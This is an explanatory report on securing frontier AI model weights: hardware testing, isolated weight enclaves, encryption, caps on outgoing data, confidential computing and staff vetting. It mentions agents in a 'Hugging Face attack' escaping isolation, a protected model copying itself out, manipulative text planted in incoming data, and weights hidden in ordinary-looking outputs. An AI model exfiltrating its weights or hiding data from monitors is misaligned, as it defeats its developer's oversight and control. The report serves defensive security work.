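The draft requires purchase contracts for accelerators to list the security features that the chips must have, including attestation and protection against tampering. Buyers must request these features by tapeout, when the designer sends the finished layout to the factory, because some of them are physical parts of the chip. For example, the draft calls for a separate store for cryptographic keys that the host computer can't read, and an identity key that the factory embeds in the chip. A software update can't add a key store that the layout lacks. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

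When the chips arrive, the developer must test a sample to confirm that the host computer can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chips reject firmware that lacks the right signature.

Testing a random sample of chips is more likely to detect tampering when more of them have been modified. If a developer receives 10,000 accelerators, of which an attacker has modified 100, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one modified chip. The chance is 26 percent if the attacker modified only ten, and 3 percent for a single chip. Detection is this likely only if the test recognises every modified chip it examines. If it recognises only half, the chance of detecting at least one of the 100 falls from 95 to 78 percent.

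A careful attacker would modify only a few chips and try to get them into the right machines. The developer can make this harder by not telling suppliers which servers are for the weight enclave, and by choosing those servers at random after delivery.

The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Inspectors usually look for differences from a part they trust. If someone changed the design before production, every chip would have the same alteration and none would stand out. An accelerator contains billions of transistors, so a small change could escape any inspection a developer could afford. The draft warns that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing could bypass all the other security mechanisms.

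### When there is only one supplier

Both documents recommend buying from several suppliers. Boyens and colleagues suggest contracts that let the buyer switch to a similar part from another manufacturer at a similar price. Few companies make frontier accelerators, though, and changing chips can mean rewriting a lot of software. Where the market offers too little choice, the draft tells developers to compensate with other safeguards, such as more testing. A stock of spare accelerators would help with shortages, but it would be expensive and the chips would soon be out of date.

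A second supplier can make theft harder or easier, depending on whether an attacker has to defeat both suppliers' products or only one. The draft requires two network encryptors from different manufacturers, in series, on each link between sites, so an attacker has to defeat both. If the chance of defeating each one is 10 percent and the two are independent, the chance of defeating both is 1 percent. But if a cluster used accelerators from two manufacturers and either type could leak the weights, the attacker would need to compromise only one. With the same odds, the chance of success would rise from 10 percent with one supplier to 19 percent with two. A second chip supplier is therefore mainly protection against shortages and sabotage, and a developer worried about theft may do better to examine one supplier closely.

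## Keeping model weights inside: networks, encryption and limits on outgoing data

A thief who can't get a drive past the guards can try to send the weights out over the network. To defend against this, a developer should first delete extra copies of the weights and gather the rest in one place, because it can't encrypt a copy it has forgotten about, and limiting the data that leaves one room doesn't protect a copy in another. It can then encrypt the remaining copies, restrict which programs can read them, isolate the machines that hold them and cap the speed at which data leaves.

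### Fewer copies, in fewer places

Training creates copies of the model weights faster than people delete them. A run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 copies. If the developer keeps only the latest three and one from each week, about 16 remain.

Those copies should be on a small number of monitored systems. RAND (2024) expects this from SL2 upwards because other safeguards, such as monitoring who reads the weights, depend on it. At SL3, it calls for weights to be kept on dedicated machines. In a separate list of controls, RAND tells companies to store weights on secure servers, not local devices, and to keep a central inventory of the models in use. The security team should also scan the site's storage for very large unlisted files, since people rarely report copies they have forgotten.

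### What encryption protects

Weights need encryption both on disk and while they move between machines. RAND also recommends encrypting them in hardware, and using hashes and digital signatures to reveal whether anyone has altered the file. The encryption key should be on a different system from the backups, and the two systems should have different administrators.

At SL5, RAND wants no back-up method for recovering a lost key, since a thief could use it too. But losing the key could then destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A developer can reduce this risk by encrypting a second copy under a different key, though that gives a thief another key to look for.

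This kind of encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because today's chips have to compute on decrypted numbers. The weights are then readable somewhere in the machine, so the developer has to control which programs run there.

### Which programs may read the weights

Most people who use a model, such as those testing its answers, don't need to read its weights. RAND's SL3 measures therefore give authorised users a software interface designed to make copying the weights difficult. The interface should offer only simple operations and contain as little outside code as possible, because every extra feature may have a flaw.

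The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether companies must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. A narrow interface makes such a cut less important because it lets many people work with the weights without being able to copy them.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* goes further and bans every program from a weight enclave unless the developer has tested, approved and signed it. A digital signature is a number calculated from the program and a secret key. If anyone changes the program, the signature no longer matches. The accelerators themselves must check signatures before running anything, including the small programs that carry out individual mathematical operations. This way, an attacker who takes over the host computer still can't run their own code on the chips.

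A signature proves that someone approved this version of a program, but the reviewer may have missed a problem. Anyone who obtains the signing key can approve any program, so the key needs as much protection as the weights.

The SL5 draft suggests firmware that accepts approved operations only in an approved sequence, to stop an attacker from combining them to leak data. The draft leaves open whether this is practical for training, fine-tuning and research into how a model works internally.

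### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The SL5 draft divides a developer's most sensitive computing into two zones. The larger one is a research network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains the weight enclaves, which hold the models that need the highest protection.

| | Research network | Weight enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Work done there | Writing code, running experiments, using lower-risk models | Training, fine-tuning and running the protected models, and studying their internals |
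| Code | New code can run in confined environments | Only tested and signed code |
| Location | Can span several data centres and offices | One building |
| Connections | Encrypted links between the developer's own sites | The research network, with a hardware cap on outgoing data |

AI researchers often run a few lines of code, look at the result and change the code, many times a day. The SL5 draft bans this interactive coding in the enclave because it would let unchecked code run beside the weights. A dishonest researcher, or an intruder using a researcher's account, could write a program that hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking results. Researchers can still work interactively in the research network, where the protected weights aren't available.

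The same separation applies to AI systems that do research. A protected model can write experiments, but the experiments run outside the enclave, in confined environments with few privileges. Otherwise, a model trying to copy itself could run its own code next to its own weights. This risk should be taken seriously because the Hugging Face attack came from agents that OpenAI was supposed to have isolated. The draft recognises the threat but doesn't yet include measures specific to it, though it says many of its defences against states should help.

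An isolated network still needs data from outside, such as training text, research papers and software. Any of these could contain an attack, including text written to manipulate an AI model that reads it. The draft requires all outside data to wait in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it. Anything suspicious goes into quarantine, and people review all of it or a sample. According to the draft, even the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The developer should therefore assume that some hostile data will get in, and rely on the enclave's other protections to keep the weights from getting out.

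### Links between buildings

Researchers in a city office can reach a distant data centre only over a cable that somebody might tap. The two encryptors described in the SL5 draft, which come from different suppliers and run in series, protect against tapping, but not against a dishonest user at either end, who sees the decrypted data.

Each encryptor must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption products. The government and its contractors can buy encryptors that the National Security Agency certifies to a stricter standard. The draft leaves open whether Level 3 is enough to stop the attackers it describes.

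An encryptor that breaks should block traffic rather than send it unprotected. With two in series, the link goes down if either one fails. If each is out of service 0.1 percent of the time, and never both at once, the link will be down for nearly 18 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours for a single encryptor. A spare pair on a second cable would help, but the draft doesn't yet specify how to arrange this.

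Encrypted links are for the research network. A weight enclave has to be in one building, and the draft bans direct network connections between enclaves. One advantage is that everything carrying weights at full speed is then behind the same walls and guards.

### Capping outgoing data

Even a well-isolated enclave has to send out the model's answers, or nobody could use the model. The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being much larger than those answers. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should still hold if an attacker takes over the enclave's software undetected.

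The shortest time a theft can take is the size of the file divided by the speed of the exit:

time = file size ÷ outgoing speed

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it out in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The last column of this table shows how much text the same connection could carry, at two bytes per token.

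| Outgoing limit | Time to take 1 TB | Time if compressed to half | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 14 hours | 5 million |
| 2 MB/s | 5.8 days | 2.9 days | 1 million |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 5.8 days | 500,000 |
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 5,000 |

A cap of 10 kilobytes a second would be generous for people inside the company. If 1,000 staff shared it equally, each could receive 432,000 tokens a day, or over 300,000 words, which is more than anyone reads. The cap could become a problem if thousands of AI agents outside the enclave also depended on the model's answers.

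A public service is much harder to fit under a useful cap. Suppose customers receive a total of a million tokens a second. That is 2 megabytes a second, so the cap has to be at least that high, and a thief who could use all of it would have the weights in under six days. The service also needs spare capacity for busy hours. Images require a still higher cap, since one 1-megabyte image uses as much of the limit as 500,000 tokens.

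These figures may help explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the cap. Some said it was incredibly useful and would hardly limit legitimate work, while others called it ineffective and severely harmful. The optimists seem right about a model that only staff use, and the sceptics about one with millions of customers. The SL5 draft says that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a developer needs other controls where this isn't true.

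Even a loose cap on outgoing data gives the security team time to notice a theft. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need 11.6 days to copy the whole weight file, so an alarm that goes off within a day would catch the thief with less than a tenth of it.

### Setting the limit

The SL5 draft gives no figure for the cap because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attackers the developer expects. A developer can calculate its own by starting with how long it needs the weights to stay safe. Suppose it wants a theft to take at least two years, and thinks a thief could compress the 1-terabyte model to half its size and still have something useful. Two years is about 63 million seconds:

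500,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 63,000,000 seconds ≈ 8,000 bytes per second

The cap should therefore be about 8 kilobytes a second. The developer should base this calculation on the smallest version of the model worth stealing, because a thief may accept a slightly worse model that can be stolen much faster.

The cap also has to apply to all exits combined. If ten enclaves each hold the same model behind a 10-kilobyte limit, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each. The theft would then take less than four months instead of 3.2 years, which is another reason to keep few copies.

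The SL5 draft suggests several ways to work within a low limit on outgoing data. The enclave can remove the model's intermediate reasoning and send only the final answer, or combine many results into a summary. A protected model can also write a short plan for an experiment that a less capable model outside the enclave carries out. At 10 kilobytes a second, a plan of 2,000 tokens can be sent in less than half a second. Delegating experiments this way could save a lot of outgoing capacity, though the weaker model may carry out the plan badly.

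The cap does almost nothing to protect small secrets. A thief could send out a ten-page description of a training method, roughly 30 kilobytes, in three seconds. A thief could also hide stolen data in normal answers, so the draft calls for monitoring for hidden messages. Even if that monitoring fails, the cap still helps protect the weights, because hidden data counts towards the limit.

### Serving customers from an isolated site

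In its 2024 description of SL5, RAND exempted models in production use from complete isolation. It said that companies would need more research before they could serve customers at that level, and recommended developing a dedicated hardware device that would hold the weights and offer only a narrow interface for AI work. This is still a priority for the experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues, who ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance among areas of AI security work.

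RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about building a site just to run finished models. Its design splits the system into strictly separate parts joined by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check critical components. RAND says companies could build such sites now with proven technology.

However, these sites have severe restrictions, with fixed software, limited connections and few people able to get near the machines. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which have far fewer users than a consumer chatbot. A data diode on incoming traffic doesn't remove the need for a cap on outgoing data, because the model's answers still have to get out.

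### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while the model is running, when ordinary encryption no longer can. The hardware creates an area that the machine's operator can't read and decrypts the weights only there. This is especially useful on rented machines, where another company controls the host computer. It also helps on the developer's own site if an attacker takes over a host computer there.

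The developer should use attestation to verify what is running on a machine before sending it a decryption key. When an accelerator starts, it records a hash of the firmware it loads and signs the record with its built-in identity key. The developer's key server checks the signature, compares the hash with a list of approved versions, and releases the decryption key only if both checks succeed. NVIDIA describes a similar software check before a system releases a model's decryption keys.

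In the SL5 draft's design, data arrives at the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host computer from the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and encrypts the results before giving the host access. A large model is usually spread over many accelerators, so those working on the same job also have to verify each other and encrypt the data they exchange.

In mid-2024, RAND described confidential computing as a new technology that wasn't ready for production, though its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step for protecting weights. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked it fourth in importance.

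Current accelerators provide part of this protection. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips have a security feature that, when turned on, encrypts traffic between the host computer and the accelerator, and between accelerators in the same protected group. It also stops unauthorized software from reading the accelerator's memory. But the weights in that memory are unencrypted, because the chip reads them constantly and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much.

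NVIDIA says that memory encryption keeps the host from seeing the weights. NVIDIA probably means host-side memory, in which case the two accounts are compatible.

The SL5 draft names several gaps in current chips:

- **Dependence on the host's processor.** Blackwell relies on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. The draft wants the accelerator to control both itself, so that a compromised host can't interfere.
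- **Physical attack.** Makers of commercial accelerators don't promise protection against someone who opens the machine or attaches equipment to it.
- **Combined operations.** Current chips have no way to stop an attacker from leaking data through a sequence of individually approved operations.

Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses the first and third gaps. Under this design, the developer doesn't have to trust the main processor, and the firmware verifies the sequence of tasks. Protecting against physical attack requires other measures, such as chips that detect tampering and erase their secrets. A physical attack is much harder in a guarded room where nobody is ever alone than in a rented data centre, but a dishonest repair technician with a careless escort could still carry one out.

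Jain and colleagues propose software that scatters the weights around the accelerator's memory, so that they are hard to reassemble from a stolen copy. The method is meant to make theft harder rather than impossible, and it fails if the attacker controls the host's operating system. The researchers have an interest in emphasising the weaknesses of existing protection, but the SL5 draft independently identifies physical attack as a gap.

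Added delay is probably one reason companies don't use confidential computing more. Jain and colleagues put the delay at around 10 to 20 percent, and say that most models serving users today run without confidential computing. That delay seems easy to justify for a model that could automate AI research, but harder for a cheap chatbot with published rivals of similar quality.

### What companies say they have in place

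The clearest public account of a cap on outgoing data is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 when the company released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had put "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, but it did not give the rate. It hoped eventually to make the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to take the weights before someone noticed.

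Anthropic described systems that detect unusual traffic and block it, whereas the SL5 cap is meant to work even if nobody notices anything. Setting the limits also made the company learn how data was leaving its systems, which it said improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Any company could get that benefit early, before its limits are low enough to stop a theft.

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 new controls and described some of the main ones. Access to the weights required approval from a second person and expired automatically. Company devices ran only approved programs, and engineers had to sign changes to sensitive code. Partners that ran its models had to use equivalent protections, including separation from other systems. Anthropic thought it might eventually need to put the weights on an isolated network, and saw the limits on outgoing data as a step towards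 that.

These measures were not meant to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic also said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Each exception may let data get around the cap on outgoing transfer speed, so the number of exceptions matters as much as the cap itself.

Anthropic's description is now well over a year old. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve ASL-3 protections, which suggests that the limits are still in place but doesn't show how strict they are now. Outsiders could judge the limits much better if Anthropic published how long it would take to send out its largest model's weights at the maximum permitted speed, counting every exit from the network and every exception to the limits. It could publish this figure without revealing where the exits are.

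Less information is available about the other two companies. OpenAI has said that its shared code repository contains no weights, which partly indicates where the weights are stored but not how fast they could be copied out. Google DeepMind's framework adopts RAND's security goals but not RAND's lists of measures, so it doesn't commit the company to a cap on outgoing data or to confidential computing.

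### Training one model at several sites

Developers can link several data centres when a frontier training run needs more power than one place can supply, but the one-building rule makes that very difficult. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters and exchange a full set of updates every ten seconds, at one byte per parameter. Each site would have to send 100 gigabytes a second, which is 10 million times a cap of 10 kilobytes a second.

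Better methods could reduce the traffic, but probably not by enough. If each site sent only 1 percent of that data, once a day, it would still average about 116 kilobytes a second. A cap loose enough to allow this would let a thief take the whole model in 100 days.

The SL5 draft suggests an alternative, delivering updates daily on encrypted drives, but only for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Sites might manage with less frequent contact during this kind of training, because each can spend much of its time generating and scoring attempts. A developer would first need to test the method on a smaller model and measure how much the daily delay slows learning.

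A fast link between two enclaves could expose the weights if someone tapped or redirected it along the way, even though both ends would have the same protection. The draft includes a request for evidence on whether two or more encryptors could make a long connection safe enough against a state. If they could, there would be a good case for relaxing the rule. Until there is such evidence, a developer that wants SL5 should plan to train each protected model in one building, and choose a site with enough power for it.

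### What isolation costs researchers

The largest drawback is probably the delay between writing code and running it. Suppose a researcher studying a model's internals normally tries 20 small changes a day, or 100 in a working week. If testing and signing take a day, and each change depends on the last result, the researcher can try only five a week.

A developer can reduce the delay by signing a general tool once and letting researchers change its settings. This works well for routine measurements, but the more the settings allow, the closer the tool comes to the interactive coding that the enclave bans. Researchers can also develop their code on a smaller model outside the enclave and use the protected model only for the final run, though some behaviour may appear only in the larger model.

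Fixing faults will take longer too. At SL5, RAND expects a company not to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical problem in a running service. Staff therefore need diagnostic tools inside the network before anything breaks. Of the measures RAND proposes for SL4 and SL5, the experts disagreed most about those that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

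Automated researchers could avoid some of the delay by preparing hundreds of experiments and submitting them together. People would then struggle to review all the code that must run in the enclave, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to let AI approve it. In 2025, Anthropic used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. Letting a model approve code that can read that model's weights would be much riskier, because the model itself is a possible insider threat, and the SL5 draft treats it as one.

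## Vetting staff and granting access

A weight enclave runs only signed programs, and someone on staff holds the signing key. Other staff approve drives for removal, escort repair crews and set the limit on outgoing data. Any of them could undo defences that would stop an outsider. A developer therefore has to rate each position by the harm its holder could do, screen the person as thoroughly as that rating requires, grant only the access the work needs, repeat the screening at intervals, and remove access when the person leaves.

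In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent identical letters to the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The senators were concerned that employees with ties to China could access the most advanced American AI systems, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). In the text published by Banks's office (2026), they asked how each company vets and monitors people in privileged roles, and whether it believes it can "robustly secure" its model weights.

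### Rating positions by possible harm

A job's rating should depend on the access it gives, whatever its title or salary. A vice-president who never touches the weights may need a lower rating than the technician who replaces drives in the enclave. The US government rates its national security positions by the damage their holders could do, under the federal rule *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* (eCFR). The lowest of the three levels covers significant or serious damage, the middle one exceptionally grave damage, and the highest "inestimable" damage.

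A developer can rate a job by what its holder could steal, alter or destroy alone, and by how long that would go unnoticed. Some jobs that sound like routine administration will rate very high. Whoever manages the list of authorized users can add a name to it, and whoever runs the approval system may be able to switch it off. These jobs should probably get the same rating as a weight custodian's, even if the people doing them never open a weight file.

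The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires developers to review every rating once a year and whenever a job's duties or access change significantly. Otherwise, an engineer who has worked on three teams may still have the permissions from all three, with a rating based only on the first job.

### The five sensitivity levels

The SL5 draft assigns every position a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Each higher level requires deeper checks and stricter duties.

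| Level | Screening | Duties that start here | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure questionnaire and baseline checks | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring | Every 18 months at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs | More often than SenL-1 |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the person and their references | Give notice of travel, accept dual authorization | More often still |
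| SenL-5 | Interviews, as at SenL-4 | Follow special rules for custodians, accept restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86". The SF-86 is the long form that applicants for a US security clearance complete, with questions about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and criminal history. The private version is modelled on it, but the employer can check the answers only against sources a private company may lawfully use.

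Interviews can reveal things that no database contains, such as a grudge against the company or an unexplained new source of money. Applicants tend to name references who like them, so the interviewer should ask each reference for someone else who knows the applicant.

The reporting duties could have helped in both of the known insider cases. At SenL-3, Linwei Ding would have had to disclose the two Chinese companies he never mentioned to Google, and Abdulrahman Alfozan would have had to report his alleged contacts with Saudi officials. At SenL-4, Alfozan would also have had to report his planned trip to Riyadh. Below SenL-3, he would not have had to report either. A spy probably won't report anything, but a company that discovers an undisclosed job or contact can suspend the person's access for breaking the rule, without first proving a theft.

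The questionnaires need protection because they collect custodians' debts, relatives and past troubles in one place, and anyone who stole them could use the details for blackmail. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A developer should keep these files on a separate system that very few people can access, and delete what it no longer needs.

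### What screening can find

Most people who fail a check are honest. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 people, one of whom is compromised, and the screening flags 80 percent of compromised people and 5 percent of honest ones. It will flag about 50 honest people, so any given flagged person has less than a 2 percent chance of being the compromised one. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a screening looks for something rare. A flag should therefore lead to a conversation, further checks or a less sensitive job, and only rarely to dismissal.

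People also change after they are hired. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began uploading files in 2022, so a check at hiring could not have found the theft. Prosecutors say Alfozan was recording meetings in September 2026, when he had been at OpenAI for about 14 months. Under the SL5 draft's 18-month schedule, he would not yet have had his first rescreening. Under a 13-month schedule, he would have been rescreened in August, when there may have been nothing to find.

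If trouble is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, the average wait for the next check is nine months on the 18-month schedule and six and a half on the 13-month one. Because the shorter schedule saves only two and a half months, the draft relies on continuous monitoring for faster warning. It also requires a new screening when someone moves to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a concern. A developer with 950 people on the 18-month schedule and 50 on the 13-month one would have a considerable workload of about 680 rescreenings a year, or 13 a week.

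New staff will want to start work before their vetting is finished. The draft allows provisional access with extra safeguards. The simplest is to give a new researcher work that involves neither the protected network nor a Red Zone until the checks are complete.

### Granting access and taking it away

Passing the checks should not be enough to get access. *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues) explains that in the US government, a person also needs a grant from the sponsoring agency and a proven need to know the specific information. A developer can copy this by tying each permission to a task and an end date. A SenL-5 custodian who looks after one model would have no access to other models, and a researcher who needs an enclave for a two-week experiment would lose access after two weeks unless someone renewed it.

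Departures need a checklist because permissions are spread across many systems. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue tells organisations to disable a departing person's accounts within a set time, revoke their credentials, hold an exit interview, recover keys and equipment, and keep control of any files the person managed. If the person held part of a cryptographic key, the developer also has to replace that part.

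Removing access on the last day may be too late. Ding downloaded the files he had collected to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google. A developer can reduce this risk by removing access to weights and sensitive code as soon as someone resigns, and by reviewing what they copied in the preceding months. It should do both for everyone who leaves, because removing access early only for suspects amounts to accusing them, and the developer would have to guess correctly who they are.

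The draft restricts what staff can do after they leave because they will still remember what they learned, but section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A developer in California can still hold former staff to confidentiality and sue over stolen trade secrets. If it wants a custodian to spend six months away from rivals, it will probably have to keep paying the custodian as an employee for that time.

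### The arithmetic of access

Even good screening leaves some risk with each person, so the total risk depends on how many people have access. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised, and the risks are independent. If *n* people have access and *p* is the risk per person, the chance that at least one is compromised is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For 1,000 people, this comes to 63 percent. For 50 people, it is 4.9 percent.

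Dual authorization, the rule that two authorized people must approve a sensitive command, means that one compromised person is no longer enough. The chance of at least two is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 reduces the risk more than requiring dual authorization for all 1,000. Doing both reduces it by a factor of more than 500. This calculation supports cutting access to the low tens, as some RAND experts wanted, at least for access that lets someone copy the weights.

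The SL5 draft requires at least one approver to be a weight custodian, which reduces the risk further. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people are custodians. A theft then requires a compromised custodian and one other compromised person. The chance of that is about 1.2 percent, compared with 26 percent if any two compromised people were enough. A large company can therefore get much of the benefit of a small group without removing everyone else's access.

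The table also assumes that any two compromised people can approve each other's requests. A developer can make collusion harder by having the system choose the second approver at random. If two of 50 people are compromised, one of them has a 1 in 49 chance of drawing the other on each request, and would need 34 requests to have an even chance of success. The developer would have to treat repeated or cancelled requests as suspicious, or the thief could keep trying. NIST similarly advises rotating approvers to reduce that risk.

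Dual authorization fails if the second person approves everything without reading it, or if one administrator can change the rule. The draft therefore calls for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. The approver also needs enough time and knowledge to review requests and refuse bad ones. An engineer who gets 60 requests a day will end up approving them without reading them.

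### Why recruitment changes the figures

To recruit an insider, an intelligence service finds out who has access, looks among them for people with debts, resentments or vulnerable relatives, and approaches the most promising. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies (Defense One, 2026).

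The independence assumption fails for two reasons. The attacker chooses its targets, so a custodian may face a much higher risk than an average employee. One recruit also makes the next easier to find, because an insider knows which colleagues are unhappy and who approves which requests. If the attacker has a 10 percent chance of recruiting a second person after compromising one of the 50, the risk of having two compromised is about 0.49 percent, four times the figure in the table. If the attacker can always recruit a second, the risk is 4.9 percent and dual authorization adds no protection.

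Limiting access to 50 people helps because an attacker has fewer people to try, but a group that small is also easier to research. The company should therefore avoid publishing their names and roles. Many staff describe their work on professional networking sites, where an attacker can search for a phrase such as "weight infrastructure" to find people to approach.

An attacker who tries to recruit employees risks being reported. If 5 percent of employees would accept an approach, 20 percent would report it and the rest would say nothing, an attacker who keeps trying has a 20 percent chance of recruiting someone before the first report (5 / (5 + 20)). If 45 percent would report it, the chance falls to 10 percent. Reporting therefore has to be easy and safe, and people at every level should know how to do it, even though the draft requires reports of foreign contacts only at SenL-3 and above.

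Employees are less likely to report pressure on their families if they expect to lose their jobs for it. A company can promise to move someone under pressure to a less sensitive job at the same pay. Nevo proposes clear procedures for AI company staff to contact government agencies when they receive threats, and suggests that some key people may eventually need special protection.

### Private vetting and government clearance

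The SL5 draft describes its five levels as the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance. They differ from a clearance most in the records that investigators can see.

| | Private vetting | Government clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The employer | A government agency or a cleared contractor |
| Records | The person's answers, references, past employers, courts, credit reports, public sources | The same, plus federal law-enforcement, financial and intelligence records |
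| Likely penalty for lying | Loss of the job | Loss of the clearance and possible prosecution |
| Non-citizens | Eligible, but foreign records can be hard to check | Rarely eligible, and then only for limited access |
| Time | Usually weeks, longer with interviews | Often more than six months for top secret |
| Who pays | The employer | The government pays for the investigation, while the company pays for the delay and for secure facilities |

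Tom Lyons spent his career at the CIA and now runs an organisation that helps companies resist economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), he says that a company hiring an engineer has no way to know whether the person draws a second salary from a programme linked to China's military, because no law requires anyone to disclose it. The government may not know either, but it has a better chance of finding out.

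Walsh and colleagues describe how a security clearance works. An agency sponsors the applicant, who completes a questionnaire and may give fingerprints. The agency checks databases and may grant interim access. An investigator then verifies the answers and conducts any required interviews, and a trained adjudicator decides whether the person is eligible. Some agencies also require a polygraph or a psychological examination. Afterwards, automated checks look for things such as foreign travel, suspicious financial activity and arrests, and the clearance holder completes a new questionnaire every five years. These checks have replaced full reinvestigations every five to ten years, which left long gaps between reviews.

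For an AI developer, waiting for a security clearance may cost more than the investigation itself. If an engineer costs the company $500,000 a year and can do nothing useful during an eight-month wait, the delay costs about $333,000. Giving the engineer other work reduces the loss, but if the company is trying to finish a model in six months, the clearance will come too late for the engineer to do the work they were hired for.

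Under the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), a developer must obtain a facility clearance before it can request security clearances for its staff. To qualify, it must have a sponsor and a legitimate need for classified information, its senior managers must hold clearances, and it must resolve any foreign ownership or influence that could put secrets at risk. It may then request clearances only for people who need them for classified work.

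Commercially developed model weights are usually not classified, so a developer could hold a facility clearance for one defence contract and still be unable to obtain clearances for the researchers who work on its main model. Clearing those researchers might require a classified contract that covers the model itself, or a new law.

Nuclear power plants already use an arrangement in between, in which the company decides who gets access with the help of government records. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require private plant operators to investigate people who will have unescorted access, assess them psychologically and watch for worrying changes in behaviour. Operators also submit fingerprints for an FBI criminal-records check. Nevo cites the Commission as a precedent for special employment rules and wants two federal agencies to design a similar process for AI staff that does not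 slow hiring too much.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships could include help with personnel vetting, but the memorandum does not guarantee any company that help and gives employers no new legal powers. Gekker and colleagues also list vetting adapted to sensitive AI work as a priority, although their experts did not rank it among the ten most important.

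A security clearance does not guarantee that someone is trustworthy. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI spied for Moscow for years while holding some of the highest clearances in the country. Government vetting lowers the risk each person poses, but the company still needs to limit access to small groups and require dual authorization.

### What employment law allows

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) limits how they can investigate candidates. If an employer hires an outside firm to look into someone's character or background, it must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report. An employer that searches public records itself generally must give the person a copy, unless they waive the right.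 The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires disclosure and permission when an outside firm prepares the report, and the employer must provide a copy before rejecting someone because of it.

Lyons objects that a company can't do a proper foreign-influence check if the candidate may read the result, since a spy could learn what the company knows. But access also lets an honest candidate point out that the investigator has confused them with someone of the same name. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, and that Congress could override specific state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would need some form of appeal, because candidates can't correct mistakes in files they haven't seen.

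Other laws affect particular parts of the process:

- **Polygraphs.** The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from asking staff or applicants to take a lie-detector test. It has a narrow exception for investigating a specific loss, so a developer can't copy the routine polygraphs that some agencies use.
- **Money troubles.** Section 1024.5 of California's Labor Code restricts the use of credit reports in hiring, but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets. That should cover weight custodians, though not every employee.
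- **Criminal records.** California's Fair Chance Act generally makes employers wait until after a conditional job offer before asking about convictions. They must then consider how the offence relates to the job.
- **Social media.** Section 980 of the Labor Code stops employers from demanding access to personal accounts, except in some investigations of misconduct. Public posts are still available.
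- **Fingerprints and iris scans.** Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written notice and a written release before a company collects them, which affects the entry checks at any Red Zone in the state.

Monitoring staff raises similar problems. California's privacy law gives employees the right to know what personal information a company collects about them and, with exceptions, to have it deleted. The SL5 draft lists the feasibility of its monitoring in California and Illinois as an open question. The confidentiality terms in an access agreement also can't stop a custodian from disclosing a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, because the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who do so.

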